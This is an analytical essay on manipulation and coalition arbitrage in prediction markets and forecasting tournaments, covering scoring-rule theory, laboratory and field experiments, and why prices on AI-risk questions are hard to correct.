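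In outline, the proof for a market scoring rule is by contradiction. As the price settles, the total amount that traders can still expect to win from the sponsor shrinks towards zero. But if the price of a separable contract settled at the wrong value, at least one trader would expect a different value. That trader could make a single correcting trade, stop, and keep an expected profit that does not shrink. The price therefore can't settle at the wrong value.

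### A coalition as one better-informed trader

The intermediate payments in a market scoring rule cancel for a coalition too. If its members move the price from 50% to 40%, then to 90%, and then to 60%, under the quadratic rule they gain a total of 0.09 if the event happens and lose 0.11 if it does not. A single trader who moved the price straight from 50% to 60% would get the same. A coalition that agrees on one probability therefore does best if its last trade leaves the price at that probability. If outsiders trade in between, the coalition resembles a single trader with several turns, a case that Ostrovsky's proof covers.

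Pooling information can't make a separable contract non-separable. That would require the coalition's estimate to equal the price whatever its pooled information turned out to be. Each member knows less than the coalition, so their own estimate is an average of the estimates the coalition might reach. If those all equal the price, the member's estimate does too, which means the contract was already non-separable before the pooling.

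Pooling beliefs can even make the forecast more accurate when a contract isn't separable. If the two employees in the example talk to each other, they learn what contract B is worth and will move its price from 50 cents to either $1 or $0.

The surplus from the quadratic scoring rule does not appear in this theory because the theory assumes a common prior, and a coalition earns that surplus only if its members disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be equal. Forecasters with a common prior can have estimates of 40%, 50% and 90% before they talk, but once they have shared everything they know, their estimates are the same and the surplus is zero.

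This assumption fits AI risk poorly. Many of the people who give widely different estimates of the chance of extinction have argued with each other in public for years. Either they have failed to learn from each other in the way Aumann described, or they started from different priors. In both cases, a coalition could exploit their disagreement wherever a sponsor pays for individual reports. Traders may also reason less well than the theorem requires, as people and AI agents have done in experiments.

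Ostrovsky's result also concerns the price near closing. A government that consults a market on AI incidents three years before the market closes may see a price that some traders have distorted on purpose and plan to correct later.

### Experiments and attempts to move real markets

Defenders of prediction markets base their case on more than theory. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers have largely concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate.

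Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the claim in a laboratory in 2006. Their participants traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100. Each trader received a clue that ruled out one wrong value, so the clues together revealed the right one. In some markets, the experimenters also paid half of the traders a bonus for raising the price. These traders did make higher offers, but the others anticipated this and became less willing to buy at high prices and more willing to sell. Prices were about as accurate as in markets without manipulators. However, the other traders knew that some participants had a reason to push the price up, and traders outside a coalition often won't know this about its members.

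A follow-up experiment, *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, added observers who did not trade but forecast the asset's value from its price. Some traders wanted the observers to make particular forecasts, and there was evidence that these traders tried to manipulate the price to influence them. The experimenters found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. A government or newspaper that reads a market on AI risk is in a similar position to these observers, although a small experiment that finds no effect does not rule one out.

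In an experiment published in 1998, Colin Camerer tried to manipulate racetrack betting by placing bets of $500 and $1,000 and cancelling them before the race. Winning bettors at a racetrack share the pool, so a large bet on a horse immediately shortens its odds. Camerer compared each horse he bet on with another in the same race that had similar odds. If other bettors had mistaken his bets for inside information, they would have backed the same horse, but on balance they hardly did. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, note that Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and that their effect seems to have vanished within about 20. Races are also repeated often, unlike most questions about AI risk, and Rasooly and Rozzi say this probably leads bettors to agree on what the odds should be.

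In the early twentieth century, American politicians sometimes bet on themselves to make their campaigns look stronger. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied such episodes and also ran their own experiment during the 2000 presidential election, placing 15 bets in two related markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. In the cases they examined, prices moved at first but soon returned to roughly where they had been.

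Rasooly and Rozzi criticise both parts of this evidence. Nobody knows how the historical prices would have moved without the manipulation, and 15 bets are too few to detect a small lasting effect. Their own, much larger experiment did find lasting effects. By the mid-2000s, Hanson knew of one apparently successful attempt at manipulation, in a market on the 1999 Berlin state election.

The Iowa exchange also capped each trader's investment at $500. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict limits like this. Such limits restrain both manipulators and the people who correct them, so the evidence may not apply to an exchange where one wealthy group can outspend everybody else. In later laboratory markets, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators could succeed.

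### Forecasting teams

The Good Judgment Project provides evidence that people who talk to each other can forecast better. Its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams that discussed geopolitical questions online. *Superforecasting* (2015), by project co-leader Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

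The project also ran prediction markets. Tetlock and Gardner report that these beat ordinary teams by about 20%, but that teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. A small group of skilled people who share evidence can therefore forecast more accurately than a market of strangers, and a market would become more accurate if such a group traded in it.

But the volunteers received a gift card for taking part, regardless of their scores, so they couldn't earn more money by agreeing on a false report. The project showed that pooling information helps when forecasters try to be accurate, but not what teams would do if a scoring rule paid them to coordinate.

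### What the position concedes

In the Cato Institute interview, Hanson compares markets with journalism and academic research, where people also pay to influence what others believe. He does not claim that markets are immune to manipulation. It would therefore be fair to judge a market on AI risk by whether it is harder to influence than an expert panel or a company's own risk report.

The argument holds only if informed traders have enough money to outbid the manipulator. Kalshi's contract on an AI research pause attracted so little money that an analyst who spotted a false price might not have earned enough to pay for the time spent on research. Sponsors can subsidise a market to give informed traders a reason to participate even if there are no manipulators to profit from.

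Traders also need to get their money back reasonably soon. Suppose a coalition holds the price of a Yes share on an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 cents, and a better-informed trader believes the chance is 2%. The trader can pay 90 cents for a No share worth 98 cents on average. Over 74 years, that is a return of little more than 0.1% a year, unless the exchange pays interest. The trader could sell earlier at a profit, but only if others had already corrected the price.

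The question must also have an outcome that someone can verify and that traders can't easily change. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* studies contracts on the price of an asset a few minutes ahead, where a trader can profit by moving the asset's price just before the contract settles. Contracts on inflation and economic growth meet this requirement better. They settle regularly on official statistics, and Galanis cites evidence that Kalshi's prices for them are roughly as accurate as professional forecasts, or more accurate.

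Hanson also points out that a market on terrorist attacks could be more accurate on average and yet miss the rare, large attacks more often, if terrorists distort it most strongly before those attacks. To reduce this danger, he suggests contracts that estimate how much harm an attack will do, as well as whether one will happen. An AI developer could have a similar motive to hold down the price of a contract on a serious accident just when its own tests look worst.

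## Does the guaranteed gain survive in a working market?

Freeman and colleagues list market scoring rules among the mechanisms that Chun and Shachter proved open to coalition arbitrage. In their slides, Freeman and colleagues go further and say that a coalition can profit unless all the forecasters agree. The theorem is narrower, because Chun and Shachter assume that somebody outside the coalition trades before each of its members, and that these outsiders would report the same numbers whatever the coalition did. They call the two conditions "rather strong". Defenders of markets rely on traders who watch the price and respond to it, so it matters what happens to the gain when either condition fails.

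### Members who trade one after another

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains that each trader in a market scoring rule in effect pays the previous trader's score. A coalition whose members trade one after another therefore receives, in total, only the score of its last report minus the score of the market price before its first trade.

Chun and Shachter do not cover this case, but the answer follows from the definition of a strictly proper rule. Suppose the last member honestly reports q, and some other final report r would pay the coalition at least as much in both outcomes. Then someone who believes q would expect at least as much from reporting r as from reporting q, and the rule would not be strictly proper. Every other final report must therefore pay less in at least one outcome, so there is no coalition arbitrage. There is also no expected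 arbitrage in Neyman and Roughgarden's sense, because the last member believes q and expects any other final report to lower the coalition's total payment.

In an LMSR with b at $100 and a price of 50%, a sceptic who puts the probability at 20% trades first, and a worried member who puts it at 60% trades immediately after. If both trade honestly, the pair makes $18.20 if the event happens and loses $22.30 if it does not, the same as if the worried member had traded alone. If they left the price at 38% instead, they would lose $27.50 if the event happens and make $21.50 if it does not, so they would do better in one outcome and worse in the other.

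So a market with only these two traders is a counterexample to the claim on the slides. In a larger market, outsiders may split a coalition's trades into several runs, and then only the last report in each run counts. If ten members trade in two runs of five, their surplus depends on whether the fifth and tenth disagree, and any disagreement among the other eight earns them nothing.

### Outsiders who trade in between

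Now suppose outsiders are sure the right price is 50% and return it there after every trade. The sceptic moves the price from 50% to 20%, and loses $91.60 if the event happens or makes $47.00 if it does not. After outsiders reset the price, the worried member moves it to 60%, and makes $18.20 if the event happens or loses $22.30 if it does not.

The pair could instead agree on a common report. Under the logarithmic rule this is the average of their log-odds, about 38%, and each of them moves the price there from 50%. These totals are a new calculation from the LMSR payment formula:

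| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Honest trades to 20% and 60% | −$73.40 | +$24.70 |
| Two trades to 38% | −$55.00 | +$43.10 |
| Gain from coordinating | $18.40 | $18.40 |

The full surplus has returned. It doesn't depend on the 50% figure, because the scores of the prices the members find appear in both totals and cancel. But the pair is guaranteed only to do better than it would by trading honestly, and it still loses $55 if the event happens.

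The pair's $18.40 gain comes from avoiding shares that cancel each other and the high prices at the end of one very large purchase. When both trade honestly, the sceptic buys about 139 No shares and the worried member buys about 41 Yes shares. One Yes and one No together always pay exactly $1, so 41 of each pay about $41 whatever the outcome. After subtracting that payout, the pair has paid $73.40 for the remaining 98 No shares. With two trades to 38%, they make the same bet by buying 98 No shares in two lots of 49, for $55.00.

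If outsiders also reset the price after the last trade, the price ends where it began, so the sponsor pays nothing overall and the $18.40 comes entirely from the outsiders. If they are right that the chance is 50%, their expected profit falls from about $24 to about $6, which gives them less reason to keep correcting the price. If they leave the last trade alone, the sponsor's cost changes but can't exceed the usual maximum of $69. A coalition therefore can't raise the sponsor's costs without limit in a market scoring rule, though it can when the sponsor pays each member a separate logarithmic score.

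The coalition hides its members' disagreement from onlookers. If the members traded honestly, onlookers would see one trade to 20% and another to 60%, but instead they see two trades to 38%.

### Outsiders who react

Outsiders who always return the price to 50% are treating other people's trades as uninformative. Traders who learn from prices would instead settle on a lower price after someone sells down to 20% than after someone sells only to 38%.

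Let z be the price that the worried member would find after the sceptic's honest trade, and z′ the price after the coordinated one. The pair's gain from reporting 38% twice becomes

18.4 + 100 ln(z/z′) if the event happens

18.4 + 100 ln((1 − z)/(1 − z′)) if it does not

When z and z′ differ, one of the two logarithms is negative. If the difference is small, the pair still gains in both outcomes. For instance, if z is 50%, this holds for z′ from about 40% to 60%.

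If outsiders react more strongly to the trades, the gain is no longer guaranteed. Suppose they treat each trade as partly informative and move the price only halfway back to 50%. They stop at 35% after the honest trade to 20%, and at 44% after the trade to 38%. Coordinating then leaves the pair $33.30 better off if the event does not happen but about $4.50 worse off if it does.

If the pair knows that outsiders will react in exactly this way, it can still guarantee a gain by choosing different reports. The sceptic can move the price to 30%, outsiders bring it back to 40%, and the worried member moves it to 50%. Compared with honest trading, the pair gains about $9 if the event happens and $17 if it does not.

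The members can also combine their trades into one, which leaves no gap for anybody to react in. A single trade to r beats the two honest trades in both outcomes if

r > pq/z and 1 − r > (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − z)

where p and q are the members' beliefs. Some r satisfies both conditions only if the right-hand sides add up to less than 1, which simplifies to

(z − p)(z − q) < 0

The price the worried member would have found must lie strictly between the two beliefs. This is when honest members would have traded in opposite directions and paid the market for positions that partly cancel. In the example where outsiders go halfway, honest trading loses the pair about $38 if the event happens and nearly $2 if it does not. A single trade to 40% loses them about $22 if the event happens and makes them about $18 if it does not.

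The pair still has to estimate how outsiders would have responded to an honest trade that never took place. A rough estimate may be enough, since a single trade to 35% does better than honest trading for any z from 35% to 50%. But if the sceptic's honest trade would have convinced everybody, the price would have stayed at 20% and the pair would have nothing to gain. With no idea how outsiders would respond, the pair can't guarantee any gain over honest trading.

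A coalition can also profit by misleading outsiders who react to prices. Ghoneim and Williamson describe a logarithmic market on whether a program will be released in March or June. One trader believes that March has a 40% chance. Another privately believes 70%, but adds ten points to whichever month the current price favours. With the example scaled up to b = $100, the first trader expects to make $19.20 by waiting for the second to report 70% and then moving the price to 40%. If the first trader moves the price to 51% beforehand, the second reports 80% instead, and the first trader's expected profit rises to $37.80.

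That extra profit depends on when the program comes out, though. The bluff makes $107.80 instead of $69.30 if the program comes out in June, but loses $67.30 instead of $56.00 if it comes out in March. Bluffing doesn't always increase profit even on average. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), honest trading in an LMSR is an equilibrium for traders who plan ahead if their private information is independent given the outcome. Two traders who have read the same leaked memo do not meet that condition.

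### Order books

Polymarket and Kalshi do not pay traders according to a scoring rule, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Their traders also don't state a probability, so a coalition has no honest report to depart from. Someone who buys at 52 cents reveals only that they think the probability is above 52%, and Chun and Shachter note that markets of this kind do not induce truthful individual reports. A coalition's trades can still be compared with those its members would have made separately.

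Suppose the best bid for a Yes contract is 48 cents and the best offer is 52 cents, with at least 100 contracts available at each price. The sceptic sells 100 contracts and receives $48. The worried member buys 100 and pays $52. Their positions cancel out whether the contract resolves Yes or No, so together they lose $4 plus any fees.

They could instead bet against each other privately at 50 cents. The sceptic gets $2 more for the same position, and the worried member pays $2 less. Together they save the $4 and the fees whatever the outcome, and neither has to change their mind or misreport anything. But they have to trust each other to pay, since no exchange holds the money.

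As in the LMSR, the pair saves money by no longer paying for positions that cancel. In an order book, however, the members must be on opposite sides of the price. Two members who believe 60% and 90% would both buy at 52 cents and have nothing to match, although in an LMSR they could still gain by coordinating if outsiders kept resetting the price. The gain from matching is the spread multiplied by the number of contracts, so it doesn't grow with the distance between the members' beliefs. A pair who believe 1% and 99% save the same $4 on 100 contracts as a pair who believe 20% and 60%. If the bid were 42 cents and the offer 58, either pair would save $16. The incentive is therefore greatest in thinly traded markets, which include most markets on AI accidents.

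The coalition has no subsidy to drain. If the pair had traded on the exchange, the $4 would have gone to whoever posted the bid and the offer. When the pair trades privately, those people lose income that helps cover their losses to better-informed traders, so they may quote a wider spread. That would make the price a little less precise and a little more expensive to correct.

The price can also lose information. Suppose the sceptic is selling because of an unpublished safety test that went well. On the exchange, the sale might lower the price for some hours before the worried member's purchase raised it again, and other traders might ask what the seller knew. In a private match, the sale doesn't move the exchange price, so other traders get no hint of the test result. The public record also omits the 200 contracts traded and the fact that two people disagreed strongly enough to bet.

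The loss is smaller if the orders are unequal. If the sceptic wants to sell 300 contracts and the worried member wants to buy 100, the pair can match 100 privately and sell 200 on the exchange. The market still receives their net order, which is what moves prices in the models that Hanson and Oprea built on. If the two share their evidence and both conclude that the chance is 30%, they have no opposite trades to match. Both will sell, and the price will reflect their evidence.

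### Tournaments and panels

The theorem applies most directly where a sponsor scores each person's forecast separately. Nobody needs to trade in between, and if participants can't see one another's forecasts, they can't react to them. Metaculus set up its first tournament for AI forecasting bots this way. According to its *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2024), the site would hide the community forecast on open questions and score only the forecast each bot had in place when the question closed.

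The series, now part of a project called FutureEval, runs three times a year with about $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions each time. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, including whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus ran 62 of the bots, and the makers of the other 111 competed for the prizes.

Suppose two of those bots give 20% and 60% on the same question. If both reported 38% instead, their combined score would rise by 18.4 points whichever way the question resolved, on Metaculus' scale of 100 points per unit of logarithmic score. The Peer score compares each forecaster with the others, but in a field of more than a hundred, that comparison would cancel only about 1% of the gain.

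Extra points do not always bring extra money, however. Metaculus considered dividing prizes in proportion to total scores but, as Metaculus' *New Tournament Scoring* explains, this gave everyone a very small share, and it wanted the best forecasters to receive more. A formula that favours top scorers can make averaging forecasts a bad idea. Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* describes a hypothetical tournament of 30 questions in which one forecaster always scores +40 and another always +10, for totals of 1,200 and 300. Suppose prizes are proportional to the square of each total. If the two made identical forecasts and each finished on 750, their combined claim on the prize money would fall by about a quarter. Their combined score would have to rise by roughly 8 points a question to offset this. The weaker forecaster would do better to copy the stronger one than to average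 with them.

Prizes based only on rank can reward partners for reporting different forecasts instead of a common one. Suppose two partners are tied for second place, 0.1 behind the leader on the quadratic score, with one question left and a single prize of $1,000. The leader reports 60%. If the partners also report 60%, they are certain to lose. If one reports 95% and the other 5%, whichever is right scores 0.9975 on the question, while the leader scores at most 0.84. The partners therefore win the $1,000 in both outcomes, even though their combined score is lower than it would be with two honest forecasts of 60%. They also create a false disagreement and move their average forecast from 60% to 50%.

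One person with two accounts could do the same, and could also collect twice for the same knowledge. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012) finds this weakness in any scheme that scores forecasters individually.

The general competition rules of Metaculus (2025) allow each person to enter only once, and anyone who enters again through another email address, identity or device forfeits all their entries. Participants may not share an account or compete as a team under one account unless the particular competition allows it, and their forecasts must be their own work. For the spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus allowed one prize-eligible bot per user and required bot makers to share their code or a description of it, and to let a staff member inspect the code. An earlier edition explicitly allowed teams. Metaculus told each team to submit only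 one bot, and paid any prize to an entity representing the team or split it evenly among the members.

A team that submits one bot can pool its information, but it has no second forecast to coordinate with the first. The rules are harder to enforce against two people who build separate bots and privately agree to share their winnings. An inspector might notice that both programs fetch a number from the same place, but the agreement to split the prize wouldn't appear in the code.

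Banning such partnerships has a drawback, because competition for prizes discourages forecasters from sharing information, a criticism Sempere and Lawsen make of Metaculus tournaments. Partners who split their winnings no longer have that reason to keep evidence from each other, so an illicit coalition might forecast more accurately than its members would alone.

If an expert panel pays each member a strictly proper score, any members who disagree can collect the whole surplus by coordinating their reports. This requires no assumption about outsiders. Paying a flat fee instead removes the surplus, though members may still want to influence the published number.

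## How long does a distorted price last?

A false price does little harm if other traders correct it within the hour, but more if it lasts for months, because journalists, investors and officials will read it in the meantime. Most of the evidence that traders correct false prices comes from a few markets that researchers watched briefly. Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on a live site.

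### A field experiment on 817 markets

The experiment covered 817 play-money markets on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the two economists chose at random whether to buy Yes shares in a market until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy No shares until it fell by 5 points, or do nothing. They then recorded the price every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days. AI was the most common topic, with 103 questions.

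The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices in the Yes and No groups. The bets were random and carried no information about the events, so the gap should have closed if prices reflected only evidence. It narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from about 3 to 8 points. So two months after a 5-point push, which cost at most Ṁ200 ($2), a typical price was still almost 3 points from where it would otherwise have been.

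In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a distorted price lasts for two reasons. When a price rises without good reason, sceptics buy more No shares, but they dislike risk and stop before the price is back where it started. Other traders take the new price as a sign that somebody knows something, and revise their beliefs towards it. In a simulated market with 11 traders, whose beliefs range evenly from 0% to 100%, about 40% of a 5-point push disappears. With 61 traders, 82% disappears. If all the traders adopt the market price as their own belief, the whole push remains.

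The field results fit this explanation. The table shows how much of the push other traders undid within a week:

| Type of market | Markets of this type | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median trading volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the push had reversed after a week.

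A matching Metaculus question probably helps traders correct a distorted price because it gives them another forecast to compare it with. Some AI questions have a match, such as those on both sites about very costly AI failures in the next several years. But a coalition could also enter forecasts on Metaculus.

Play money does not seem to explain the results. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices up or down by 4 points in 110 of them, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days. Prices recovered faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were more active.

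Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because they traded only once in each market and a determined manipulator could trade repeatedly. They also expect a price change of the same size to last longer in a very large market, where it costs more to reverse and looks more like the result of informed trading. However, the price changes they made were small enough to be plausible, and a sudden large jump might persuade fewer people.

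Most questions about AI catastrophe would not have qualified for the experiment. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would resolve after 2025, and they say very long-run markets may be easier to manipulate. Their spending limit also excluded many markets priced near 0% or 100%.

### Laboratory markets that manipulators spoiled

In the earlier, reassuring laboratory experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses. Several manipulators also shared the same goal, so each had a reason to let the others take the losses. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed both obstacles to manipulation.

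Their eight traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two times out of three. In 16 of 20 rounds, a manipulator who knew the true value and held a third of all the cash joined them. The experimenters ignored manipulators' trading profits and paid them only according to how much money observers put on the wrong outcome.

Without manipulators, the average price correlated at 0.69 with the price that the combined clues justified, or at 0.59 when traders had extra cash. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Observers who had never taken part in such a market did worse than chance, and their investments correlated at −0.51 with the truth.

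The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, so the balance between outstanding bids and offers still contained information. The five observers who earned the most relied on that balance instead of the price. Trading volume was also unusually high when a manipulator was present, which could serve as a warning.

Hanson's argument that manipulators attract informed traders assumes that manipulators lose money to those traders. But in an experiment by Deck and colleagues, manipulators who knew more than anyone else made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9%. An AI company would also know more than other traders in a market on its own safety tests. Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured these manipulators and ran only one session with them, so their experiment shows that a market can fail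 this way but not how often it would.

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, also tested whether people still trust a market that somebody may be manipulating. They ran 196 markets, each with eight traders and four managers. One of three possible states was true. Half of the traders could rule out one false state and the other half could rule out the other false state, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. The managers watched the prices and voted on a policy. The right policy earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost 400, and a safe option paid 100.

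In some rounds, two of the traders earned 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Without these manipulators, the true state had the highest price in more than 90% of markets. With them, it had the highest price in 75% of markets when everyone knew they were present, and in 68% when the others knew only that there was a 50% chance they were present. The manipulators mostly made the prices less informative rather than making the false state look most likely.

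Managers also did worse when they only suspected manipulation. When a market had no manipulators but the managers couldn't be sure of that, always following the highest price would have earned a manager 374 units on average. Their actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less. When there were manipulators, the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 units from the safe option, even though following the price would still have earned more than 100. A rumour that a coalition is active in a market on AI risk could likewise lead officials to ignore an accurate price.

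### How much money a coalition needs

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* describes a computer simulation of 100 well-informed bettors and one "whale", who has far more money than any of them and always values the contract 10 points too high. In this model, each bettor's order is proportional to their budget and to the gap between their belief and the price. Buying and selling therefore balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by money. If everyone else is right on average, the lasting error in the price is

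whale's share of the money × whale's own error

In the simulations, a distorted price lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly or tended to copy the price. When they copied it completely, the price swung back and forth. A single bettor with 40% of the money moved the price by 4 points, and it took roughly that share to cause a meaningful error, though the threshold would differ with other settings.

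The 40% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because this whale is sincere and stops buying when the price reaches its own valuation. A coalition that wants a high price for other reasons may buy at any price, as if the event were certain. If everybody else believes 5%, the same formula implies that such a coalition can hold the price at 10% with only about 5.3% of the money in the market:

0.947 × 5% + 0.053 × 100% ≈ 10%

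Pushing the price down takes more money. If everyone else thinks the event has a 10% chance, a coalition that bets as if it were impossible needs half the money in the market to hold the price at 5%. In a market on an unlikely AI accident, it therefore takes far less money to exaggerate the danger than to hide it. Both calculations assume that the other traders stick to their own beliefs. If they learn from the price, the coalition needs less money.

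### Traders who gain from the price itself

An outside incentive is a gain a trader gets from the market price or the outcome, apart from the market's own payments. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) finds that a price can often still be informative when a trader has such an incentive, if everyone knows about it. The trader makes a costly move that someone with different information would not find worthwhile, so the other traders trust it.

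A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose a researcher knows the result of a safety test. The chance of an accident is 30% if the test went badly and 10% if it went well. The researcher's funder will pay them $20 if other traders end up believing 30% instead of 10%. The market is an LMSR with b at $100, where someone who believes q but moves the price to r gives up an expected profit of

100 × [q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))]

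If the test went well, moving the price to 30% costs the researcher $11.63, so it is worth lying to get the $20. Other traders who know about the funder will therefore not believe a move to 30%. Moving the price to 38% would cost the researcher $20.19 if the test went well, which is more than the $20, but only $1.40 if it went badly. The others can therefore conclude from a price of 38% that the test went badly, and they bring the price back to 30%, where it reflects everything the researcher knew.

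Suppose the others don't know whether the researcher has such a funder, and think it unlikely. A researcher with no outside incentive and a bad test result would move the price to exactly 30%, so the others take that move as a sign of a bad result. A funded researcher with a good result can make the same move at a cost of $11.63 and collect the $20. The price then no longer shows how the test went. Chen and colleagues found that this happens when the incentive is uncertain and large enough. In the example, a payment of less than $11.63 would not make the lie worthwhile.

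This helps explain why the experiments had different results. In the reassuring 2006 experiment, the other traders knew about the manipulators' bonus and could allow for it. When Choo and colleagues left traders unsure whether manipulators were present, prices were somewhat less reliable than when all traders knew.

Many traders in AI markets could have a financial reason outside the market to push its price up or down. An investor who has bet against chip makers gains if a pause in AI training looks likely, and an investor in an AI company that is about to sell shares gains if a serious accident looks unlikely. Safety organisations and campaigners benefit from a high price if donors give more when the risk looks high. Companies that oppose regulation benefit from a low price.

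People who share a funder may want to move the price in the same direction without having agreed to do so. If they do form a coalition, the funder can reimburse their trading losses, so no member has a reason to leave those losses to the others. But grantees who all trade the same way may just share a belief, and the funder may have chosen them because of it.

There is no documented case of investors, grantees or campaigners moving the price in an AI market to influence the people who read it. The known suspicions about AI markets concern people who seem to have known an outcome in advance. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because small attempts to move a price look like ordinary trading.

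Election markets are the closest comparison. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined two years of individual transactions in a market on the 2012 US presidential election and warned that such markets are potentially vulnerable to "deep-pocketed partisans". In 2024, a French trader temporarily raised Donald Trump's price on Polymarket by betting $45 million on him. Trump won the election, but observers can't tell from such a bet alone whether the trader is confident or wants to create headlines.

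Disclosure would help readers discount a biased trader's bets, but Polymarket's users trade under pseudonyms. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a manipulator who doesn't care about losses and pretends to have received one of the most favourable pieces of evidence. They suggest limiting how far a trade can move the price, but a coalition might get around the limit by splitting its purchase among many accounts.

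Some traders with outside incentives can also affect the event they bet on, as an AI company can when it decides whether to pause training. *Big Players ravage prediction markets* (Hanke and Koppl, 2026) argues that in such markets, small traders put less effort into finding out the truth and more into following the powerful trader.

### Why prices on AI risk are hard to correct

The long wait for a payout deters traders from correcting a distorted price, even on questions that resolve long before 2100. Suppose a Yes share on a ten-year question costs 10 cents and the true chance is 5%. A No share costs 90 cents and will pay 95 cents on average. Buying it returns an average of 5.6% over the ten years, or about 0.5% a year, and a savings account may well pay more.

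In general, if the price is p, the true chance is q, savings earn r a year and the question runs for T years, buying No is better than saving only if

(1 − q)/(1 − p) > (1 + r)^T

and buying Yes is better only if

q/p > (1 + r)^T

If savings earn 4% a year and the true chance is 5%, traders who hold their shares to the end have no reason to correct any price within these ranges:

| Length of question | Prices not worth correcting |
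|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% to 8.7% |
| 3 years | 4.4% to 15.5% |
| 10 years | 3.4% to 35.8% |
| 25 years | 1.9% to 64.4% |

Most of each range lies above the true value, so a coalition has more room to overstate the probability of an unlikely accident than to understate it.

A distorted price can also last longer in a small market, because the potential profit may be too small to justify the research needed to correct it. Manifold's market on an AI loss-of-control incident had about 27 traders, the average per market in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment.

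Unclear wording, as in Kalshi's contract on an AI research pause, makes it riskier to correct a distorted price. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 5% chance of a real pause, and otherwise a 10% chance that the exchange will count an ordinary delay as one. A Yes share is then worth 14.5 cents (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), so a price well above 5% might not be a mistake. Outsiders can't tell how much of the price comes from the chance of a real pause rather than from the wording. On Manifold, the user who created a market usually also decides how it resolves, and could belong to the coalition.

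In a market on human extinction, nobody can collect on a Yes share, while anyone who buys No wins if people survive to be paid. So a coalition that wants a low price can profit by pushing it towards zero, and nobody who trades for money has a reason to push it back. With smaller accidents, it is easier to exaggerate the risk than to understate it. Catastrophes that some people survive fall in between, because money may be worth less to the survivors. If a dollar would be worth half as much to a trader afterwards, a Yes share that pays $1 on an event with a 10% chance is worth only about 5 cents to them now.

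Manipulation can also be free in markets that guide decisions. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that traders in these markets bet on what will happen if decision-makers choose a particular option, and that trades on rejected options become void. Suppose a government asks traders how likely a serious AI accident is with and without a licensing law. A coalition that wants the law could push up the price in the "without" market. If the government then passes the law, the exchange cancels those trades and the coalition gets its money back.

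### Interest, subsidies and shorter questions

One remedy for long waits is to pay interest on traders' stakes. If an exchange paid the same 4% as a savings account, any trader who corrected a wrong price could expect to earn more than the savings account pays, and the ranges in the table would disappear. The reward would still be small. The trader who buys No at 90 cents on the ten-year question would earn about 4.4% a year instead of 4% for taking a risk.

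A sponsor can also subsidise the market. In an LMSR with b at $100, a trader who moves the price from 10% to the correct 5% expects to make only $1.67. Raising this to $1,000 would require a b of about $60,000, which would multiply both the cost of pushing the price and the sponsor's maximum loss by 600. The trader would also have to risk about $41,500, for an expected return of 2.4% over the life of the question. The subsidy increases the amount a trader can earn but not the rate of return, so it doesn't solve the problem of long waits unless the exchange also pays interest.

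Shorter questions are a third option, but splitting a ten-year question into ten one-year questions isn't enough. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and a 5% chance is about 0.51%. A trader who corrects the yearly price from 1.05% to 0.51% still earns only about 0.5% a year.

Questions with shorter deadlines work better if they ask about more common events, such as smaller AI incidents. If the price implies a 50% chance of such an event within a year and the true chance is 40%, a No share costs 50 cents and is worth 60 cents on average, an expected return of 20%. These questions also resolve often enough to show which traders forecast well. But somebody still has to judge, outside the market, what a run of small incidents implies about the chance of a catastrophe.

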